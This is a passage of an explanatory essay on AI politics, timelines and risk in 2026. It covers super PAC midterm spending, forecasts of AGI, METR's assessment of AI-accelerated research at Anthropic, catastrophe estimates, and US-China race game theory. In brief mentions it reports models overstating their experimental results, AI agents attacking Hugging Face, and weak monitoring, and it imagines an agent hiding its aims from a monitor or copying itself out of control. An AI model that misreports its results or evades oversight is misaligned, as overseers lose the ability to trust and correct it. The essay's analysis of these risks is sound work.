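Some Democrats have been nearly as protective of the industry. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Former House speaker Nancy Pelosi had publicly opposed the bill. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, favored a federal pause on state AI laws. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, celebrated Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion on data centers in his state. Like Trump, these governors had jobs and tax revenue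 to consider.

Several politicians have since moved toward regulation. Newsom signed a milder safety law in 2025, and in September 2026 he ordered officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. Days later, Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced his own plan to regulate AI. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes such plans as a rush among possible presidential candidates for 2028. These politicians may be sincere, but their ambition suggests that they expect caution to be popular.

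### What the industry's money bought

AI companies and their critics both paid to influence the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two political networks, Leading the Future and Public First, each have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections.

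AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The often-quoted figure of $250 million also includes the cryptocurrency industry, which spent more than twice as much. These were some of the contests that AI money entered:

| Contest | Spending by AI groups | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
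| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Colorado's 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques won the primary, then lost |
| North Carolina's 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation group, $612,000 against her later | Buckhout won the primary, then lost |

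Most of the race-by-race figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, but counts differ between sources. White puts AI spending for Graham at nearly $4.1 million, while Newsweek puts it at $4.5 million.

The two networks spent far more on the Bores race than on any other. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million spent on him, about 42% of everything the networks spent in the primaries. Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. If the aim was to scare other politicians away from the subject, it doesn't seem to have worked.

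Both networks then became cautious. Shortly before the November election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its late money into safe seats. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that spending on safe seats makes a super PAC's win rate close to meaningless. White's example is Fairshake, the crypto network on which the AI networks modeled themselves. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

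### What the midterms can show

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centers helped Democrats take both houses of Congress on 3 November. Democratic campaigns and allied groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers, nearly twice the total spending of AI super PACs. Annie Andrews, who beat Graham in South Carolina, called her "Data Center Darline". In Ohio, Sherrod Brown attacked Senator Jon Husted for giving $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations. Husted had sponsored a bill to stop data centers from raising household electricity costs, so even Republicans who supported the industry felt they needed some protection from it.

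Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI boosters, but this means little without knowing how many boosters kept their seats. If 87% of the Republicans in close districts were boosters, we would expect 13 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if AI had made no difference. The whole party also did badly. Voters were angry about prices and corruption, and the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm. Political money of every kind did badly too, including Elon Musk's in Texas, as Gioino (2026) describes in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*. A better test would compare boosters and skeptics from the same party in equally close districts.

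The ballot measures are clearer evidence because they were only about data centers. Voters went against data centers in 40 of 41. Opponents presumably put many of these measures on the ballot where they expected to win, which would inflate the count, but the results leave little doubt about how voters in those places felt.

None of this was a vote on superintelligence. A person can vote against a data center because of noise, water use or electric bills while using a chatbot every day and hoping for a better one. Building the same data center in another state or in Norway would satisfy the neighbors but do nothing for people who fear a loss of control. Politicians can infer from the results that opposing the AI industry is politically safe and sometimes advantageous, but not that voters would reward a ban on superintelligence. A newly elected Democrat might reasonably conclude that electric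 bills are the better issue.

### Whether the alliance can hold

The people in this alliance agree that companies shouldn't decide alone how far AI goes, that children need protection from chatbots, and that somebody outside the companies should have the power to stop a dangerous system. They disagree about who that should be. Sanders wants an act of Congress and a new department. Bannon prefers executive action by Trump because he thinks legislation would take too long. Sanders, however, calls Trump's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing". Hawley would use an existing department, while DeSantis defends the powers of the states. Conservatives who distrust Washington may fear a federal agency that can approve or forbid software almost as much as they fear the software.

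Sanders and Bannon disagree more deeply about China. Sanders wants a treaty with Xi Jinping, and he cites Ronald Reagan's nuclear agreement with Mikhail Gorbachev as proof that a conservative can make one. Bannon wants to "quarantine" the entire AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, denying it chips and access to American technology. Sanders and Casar's bill also calls for export controls, but Sanders would use them to help prevent superintelligence everywhere, while Bannon wants a permanent separation. China would have less reason to sign a treaty if it expected to stay cut off regardless.

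They also disagree about how long a ban should last and who should profit from the AI that is still allowed. The statement Bannon and Beck signed would let the ban end once scientists and the public were satisfied, while Sanders wants it to be permanent. In June Sanders also proposed a public wealth fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Many conservatives would call that confiscation. The fund might also cause trouble for his own side, because a government that owned a large stake in AI companies would lose money by restricting them.

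These differences hardly mattered in July 2025, because senators who otherwise disagreed could all vote to strike one clause. Passing a ban is much harder because its supporters have to agree on a definition, an agency, penalties and a policy toward China, and a dispute over any of these can lose votes. The Democrats who take over Congress in January won't be able to pass one alone while Trump is president. If he vetoed it, an override would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted, so supporters would need many Republicans. Narrower bills on child safety or outside testing have a better chance, and Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, have already written such bills together.

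## How soon and how dangerous

A member of Congress choosing between a ban on superintelligence and a narrower bill on testing needs some idea of how soon such a system might arrive and how much harm it could do. Published forecasts of its arrival range from 2027 to the middle of the century, and estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from roughly zero to near certainty. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from people answering different questions.

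### Dates and milestones

Most of the dates below come from interviews, a debate or company announcements. The exception is *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), which reports a Forecasting Research Institute poll of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments).

| Who and when | Milestone | Date | Probability | Interest in the outcome |
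|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None given | Runs OpenAI, which has made this date a goal |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years | None given | Chairs Google DeepMind; chief scientist of Alphabet |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive things people typically can | Before 2028 | 65%, provisionally | Co-founded DeepMind |
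| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None given | Hosts a podcast on AI; invested in Erdil's company |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Before 2029 | About 20% | Co-founded Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI agents |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | 50% | As above |
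| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, April and May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | 50%, assuming it happens this century | Varies; superforecasters have no obvious stake |

The dates given by Legg and the superforecasters are about twenty years apart, but they refer to different levels of ability. Legg's forecast is for AI that can do what an ordinary person can. The superforecasters' is for AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every desk job, so the date depends on the occupation that AI takes longest to master. Suppose AI reaches Legg's level in 2027, meets the superforecasters' standard in 495 of 500 occupations by 2032, and meets it in the last five in 2047. Both forecasts would be right, but for most office workers the important change would have come by 2032.

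The milestones don't explain the whole gap. The panel answered before most of the year's results in mathematics, and Legg answered after them. The panel's question also assumed that the milestone would be reached this century, which made the panel's dates earlier.

People who give similar dates for AGI can also disagree about what counts as AGI. Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind together and their dates are close, but Hassabis has suggested testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which very few people could do.

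Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined answers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, a date that Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites. When Grace's team asked other respondents the same question about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should have been about the same. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date for tasks was 2060.

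Patel and Erdil disagree more directly. In June 2025 Patel thought AI wouldn't learn on the job as well as a person until about 2032, and early in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By 13 November 2026, when he published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he had changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. Two weeks later Erdil gave much longer estimates in a debate that Patel published. But even Erdil gives AI a one-in-five chance of surpassing every human expert before 2029, and a government that took that estimate seriously would already be acting urgently.

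### What Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and the public mostly the same questions about AI's future. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI could handle 80% or more of their current job by then. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

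*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the technical report, describes the survey design. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 members of an online panel and weighted their answers to match the adult population. Half of them answered about 2027 instead of 2030. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all departments, without weighting. Members of the public could answer "don't know", as 12 to 21% did on each question, and the researchers left those answers out. If the Nobel question drew a typical share of "don't know" answers, only about a third of all the adults who answered it, including those who said "don't know", expected such a discovery by 2030. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the 39% had risen to 44%.

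Anthropic's employees use frontier models all day, which probably makes them better informed. They also chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress, and many of them own part of it. The survey can't separate these explanations.

The survey's most dramatic figures need care because they are outputs of Anthropic's economic model, and nobody in the survey had to predict a growth rate. The researchers fed each person's answers into the model, which gave median US growth in 2030 of 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, people did forecast growth, and the median AI company employee, economist and member of the public all expected 2.5% a year. Either AI workers haven't thought through what their beliefs imply for the economy, or they expect obstacles that Anthropic's model leaves out.

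### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Patel's forecast depends on AI doing much of the research that produces better AI. The best evidence about whether this is happening comes from inside Anthropic, where METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

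The public part of the estimate uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year.

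Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. But one detail counts against the suspicion that the company exaggerates its progress. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version of the same report called a factor of two plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

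Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work researchers get done. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The pace of progress is the sum of the rate at which computing power grows, *c*, and the rate at which algorithms improve, *a*. For the total to double while *c* stays the same, algorithms have to improve at a rate of 2(*c* + *a*) − *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*a* times the old rate. If *c* and *a* started out equal, that is three times the old rate.

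Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the pace of discovery depends equally on labor and on computing power for experiments, so it grows with the square root of each. Tripling the pace with the same chips therefore takes nine times the labor. She raises this to roughly ten times because the easy ideas are found first, though she stresses how uncertain the estimate is. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelve times.

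Cotra writes that if this process compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But the same square root is a reason for doubt, because each doubling of discovery takes four times as much labor unless the supply of chips also grows. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's finding as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, since a shortage of computing power for experiments might still slow it later.

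OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents finished, without help, 46% of the everyday research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of the hard programming tasks for running finished models.

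Those results look modest beside METR's best-known measure, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, says this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in early 2026. An agent that could do half of all 12-hour tasks should finish far more than 46% of three-hour tasks. Real research is evidently harder for agents than benchmark tasks of the same length, perhaps because nobody has written down exactly what counts as success. The benchmarks are also becoming less useful, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

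In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with an important idea of their own. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar weakness. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had worked on those questions rejected what the agents wrote.

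These findings are consistent with AI having become an extremely fast research assistant with poor judgement about what to try. METR's finding favors Patel and Hassabis, since fast assistance seems to have been enough to double the pace. Epoch AI's favors Erdil, because a process that still needs people for its best ideas can't run much faster than people have them. OpenAI's figures fall in between. A doubling in seven months is the pace Altman would need to meet his 2028 goal, but an agent that fails at most of the hard programming is not yet an automated researcher.

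People have also been wrong before about why AI progress sped up. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which human researchers invented.

### What a probability of catastrophe means

Public figures have put numbers on the danger too, usually because an interviewer asked.

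| Who | When | Probability | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | About 20% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2024 | 70% | AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity |
| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | 10 to 20% | Human extinction within 30 years |
| Elon Musk | February 2025 | 20% | "Annihilation" |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
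| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | September 2025 | Near certainty | Extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods |
| Yann LeCun | 2026 | About zero | Human extinction |

These probabilities of human extinction are degrees of belief, roughly the odds at which the speaker would take a bet if winnings could be collected. They can't be checked like a weather forecaster's 20% chance of rain, which can be tested by seeing whether it rains on about a fifth of such days.

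The estimates also cover different outcomes. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include a lasting dictatorship in which everyone survives. Yudkowsky and Soares describe what would happen if somebody built superintelligence, while Hinton's figure has to allow for the chance that nobody does. Suppose one person thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone builds it in the next 30 years and a 95% chance of disaster if they do. Another is sure it will arrive and puts the chance of disaster at 19%. Both would tell an interviewer 19%, but the first should want a ban and the second might prefer to fund safety research.

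A speaker may also adjust the number out of modesty. Hinton has said that he would put the risk above 50% based only on his own view of the evidence, but that he gives a lower figure because people he respects are less worried.

Even experts answer such questions inconsistently. In Grace's 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is included in the first, so it can't be more likely, but naming a cause makes it easier to imagine.

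Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. They are right that the difference between 10% and 20% means very little here. But a government that does nothing is also relying on an estimate, that the risk is small enough to ignore, and it has no better basis for that one. A person's recommendations may be more useful than their number. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). We can judge how worried he is from that request, because it is an awkward one for someone in his job to make.

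### The danger of today's models

Existing models are easier to assess than future ones. On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or conduct that its developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

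METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models.

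How quickly the models improve directly affects how dangerous they are. If they are safe mostly because of what they can't do, each improvement reduces the safety margin, and METR thinks improvements are coming about twice as fast as before. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did little damage largely because their abilities were limited. An optimist has to expect safeguards to improve at least as quickly as the models.

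### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several of these people have made forecasts whose deadlines have passed. Musk said in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years, and in April 2024 that it would probably be smarter than the smartest person within two. AI still can't do a good plumber's work or run a company by itself. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Hospitals are still short of radiologists, and Hinton has since admitted that he spoke too broadly.

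Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Fourteen months later, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect on the US labor market, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. The headline is premature because Amodei's five years run until 2030, but nothing so far supports the early end of his range.

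Other forecasts were much too slow. Grace's respondents expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took three. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but AI reached that standard in July 2025. Even OpenAI was too cautious in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), where it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

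Legg has kept unusually close to the forecast for human-level AI that he published in 2011, which centered on 2028. At the time, most of his colleagues considered the subject slightly embarrassing.

People have tended to underestimate how quickly AI would master tasks with checkable answers, and to overestimate how quickly it would change hospitals, offices and the physical world. If that continues, Patel may be too optimistic about the best experts in every other field but roughly right about AI researchers, whose work is largely mathematics and code. People worried about recursive self-improvement care mostly about AI research.

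Warnings of danger are harder to score. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and little harm followed. In July 2023 Amodei told the Senate that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. No such attack is known to have happened, but he was forecasting an ability, which people could have for years before anyone used it. By contrast, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the AI experts put it at 3%. The superforecasters turned out to have underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. Their low extinction estimate could still be right, but they no longer have a strong record of forecasting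 AI to support it.

### What would change people's minds

The dispute about dates should narrow soon. Epoch AI could repeat its experiment with another human method that the models haven't seen. If agents matched that method, and the scientists behind the unpublished questions started accepting what agents write, Erdil would have good reason to shorten his estimate. If labs kept giving agents more work but progress stopped accelerating, that would suggest that chips or ideas had become the limit, and Patel and Altman would have reason to lengthen their estimates. Another test is whether OpenAI has its automated researcher by March 2028.

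Evidence about danger is less likely to settle the disagreement. An agent that deliberately hid its aims from a well-designed monitor, or copied itself out of a company's control, ought to alarm LeCun, though he could blame bad engineering, as he did after the Hugging Face attack. Yudkowsky and Soares ought to become more hopeful if researchers could read a model's goals from its internal numbers and prove the reading correct, for instance by finding bad goals that another team had secretly planted. A few more years without a disaster would reassure most people but not Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a dangerous system to behave well until it is strong enough not to.

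## Whether there is a race and whether it can be stopped

A government that believes superintelligence may be near and dangerous still has to guess what its rivals would do if it held back. Most American advocates of racing assume that China would carry on alone, while most advocates of a treaty assume that China's leaders would rather keep control of AI than win the race. Both assumptions concern a few people in Beijing who rarely explain their thinking in public.

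### What Chinese officials say

Chinese leaders often talk about keeping AI under control but hardly ever mention superintelligence. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Six months later Premier Li Qiang asked for a global framework for governing AI as soon as possible. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects these and many similar statements. MIRI wants an international halt and picked encouraging examples, but some of the people quoted are very senior.

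Xi Jinping gave the fullest account of his position at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint about American limits on chip sales. He praised open-source AI and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Before the conference, 29 countries signed an agreement with China to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. George Chen, a consultant quoted in Fortune (2026), sees the organization as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains.

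Xi's ministries repeat these themes. In March 2026 a defense ministry spokesman, asked about reports that the US Department of War wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI, said that people must control all relevant weapon systems (Xinhua, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026). In June a foreign ministry spokeswoman said AI shouldn't become a field of confrontation between major powers (Zhao, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*, 2026).

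China gives up little by making these statements. It is behind and would gain if the leading country slowed down. It also wants better chips, which gives it good reason to sound responsible. None of the statements commits China to stop at any level of capability, but Beijing could probably enforce such a commitment on its own companies. It halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group in 2020, and since 2023 it has made companies register their chatbots before offering them to the public. The chatbot rules are largely about political content, but the same officials could ask companies about other things.

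### What Chinese companies say

Some Chinese executives talk about AGI much as their American competitors do. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company was aiming for AGI and that its problem was getting chips, not money. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was certain but only a beginning, and that the eventual goal was artificial superintelligence. Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, while Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in one year.

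The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to get factories, hospitals and offices to use AI, with a target of 90% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2030. It sets no date for AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, but the phrase can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI".

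### The argument that the race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the core of his argument: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." He finds that the strong version of the story comes almost entirely from the West, and that many of the people who tell it gain from the investment and light regulation it helps to justify. He says the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies. He makes the same point in a later article, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, whose full title ends "but U.S. companies are".

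Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology executives promoted the idea of a race in newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings. Marc Andreessen, for instance, called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. Politicians of both parties adopted the idea. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing that May at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, said America had to beat China, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". At the same hearing, Sam Altman asked for sensible regulation "that does not slow us down".

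The executives' motives don't make the story of a race false, and the claim that only Westerners tell it has weakened. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators were saying in July 2026 that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage in the race. Wu's speech is also hard to reconcile with the view that the contest is among Americans. Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of the Chinese state is better supported. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still judged in October that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

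Governments have misjudged a rival's progress before. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb, and it continued even after American investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near building one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns against repeating the mistake, notes evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI, and recommends spending heavily on intelligence about China's real progress.

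### Evidence of competition

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a license, but that there was "a paucity of orders" because the Chinese were trying to build their own.

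If Bessent is right about the orders, they are evidence against China racing to reach superintelligence first. A government desperate to win that race would take every good chip it could get, while one that wanted an independent industry in ten years might accept worse chips now. But Chinese companies may be smuggling or renting chips, and the terms of the American licenses may have put some buyers off.

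US officials also accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, three US security agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and called the practice "industrial-scale". Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. If true, the accusation is good evidence that these companies want to catch up and are not too concerned about how they do it. It is weaker evidence that they could take the lead, since distillation works best when someone else has already built a stronger model.

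China and the United States are therefore competing hard over chips, customers and military technology, but there is much less evidence that China's government is trying to reach superintelligence first. It could start trying if Chinese leaders came to believe that America was close to getting there. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a set of British essays whose contributors fear that talk of an arms race could start one.

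### A two-player example

A simple game shows how this could happen. The numbers are invented for illustration. Two countries each decide whether to race or hold back:

- A country that races alone gets 10, and the one left behind gets 0.
- If both race, each gets 5.
- If both hold back, each gets 8.
- A catastrophe costs both of them 100, whoever caused it.

If there is no risk of catastrophe, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 10 instead of 8 if the rival holds back, and 5 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both countries race and get 5, although both would have got 8 by holding back. This is a prisoners' dilemma, a term Martin applies to Anthropic and OpenAI in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

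Now suppose that any racing, by one country or both, brings catastrophe with probability *p*. Racing against a rival that holds back is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. This drops below 8 once *p* exceeds 2/110, about 1.8%. Above that level, a country that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. But racing is still the best reply to racing, because the danger is there anyway and a racer at least gets a share of the prize. At a 5% risk, the average results for one country are:

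| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 8 | −5 |
| Race | 4.5 | −0.25 |

The game now has two stable outcomes, and which one the countries reach depends on how much they trust each other. Holding back is the better choice for a country if the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than (5 − 5*p*)/(3 + 105*p*), where *p* is the risk of catastrophe. A country that puts that risk at 5% needs to be 58% sure that its rival will hold back. At 10% it needs to be 33% sure, and at 20% only 17%.

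Beliefs about danger and trust therefore change each government's incentives. Two governments that both fear a catastrophe can reach an agreement that neither has much reason to break. If one thinks the danger is a hoax, it will race, and the other should expect that and race as well. A Chinese official who took Trump's posts literally would have to plan for the United States to race. Americans who assume Xi's warnings are insincere likewise expect China to race.

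The example assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which is probably wrong. If one racer brings a 5% risk and two together bring 10%, a country facing a determined racer gets −5 by holding back and −5.5 by joining in. It should therefore hold back even without an agreement.

Competition could add danger by tempting developers to cut corners on safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team in their model has some skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the AI, and that team's *s* is the probability that the AI works safely. A team gets 1 if its own AI works safely, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

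Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety level *s*. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. If it cuts its own safety just enough to win, it can expect almost *s* − Δ. The follower therefore gains from cutting safety only when *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader can be as safe as Δ/*e* without being overtaken. The same lead allows much more safety when enmity is low. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* is 0.4, the chance is 50%, and if *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

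Armstrong and his colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's skill, because teams take more risks when they know they are nearly level. This is a reason for some caution about the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, and information that lets countries check an agreement could reduce the danger.

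### Deterrence by sabotage

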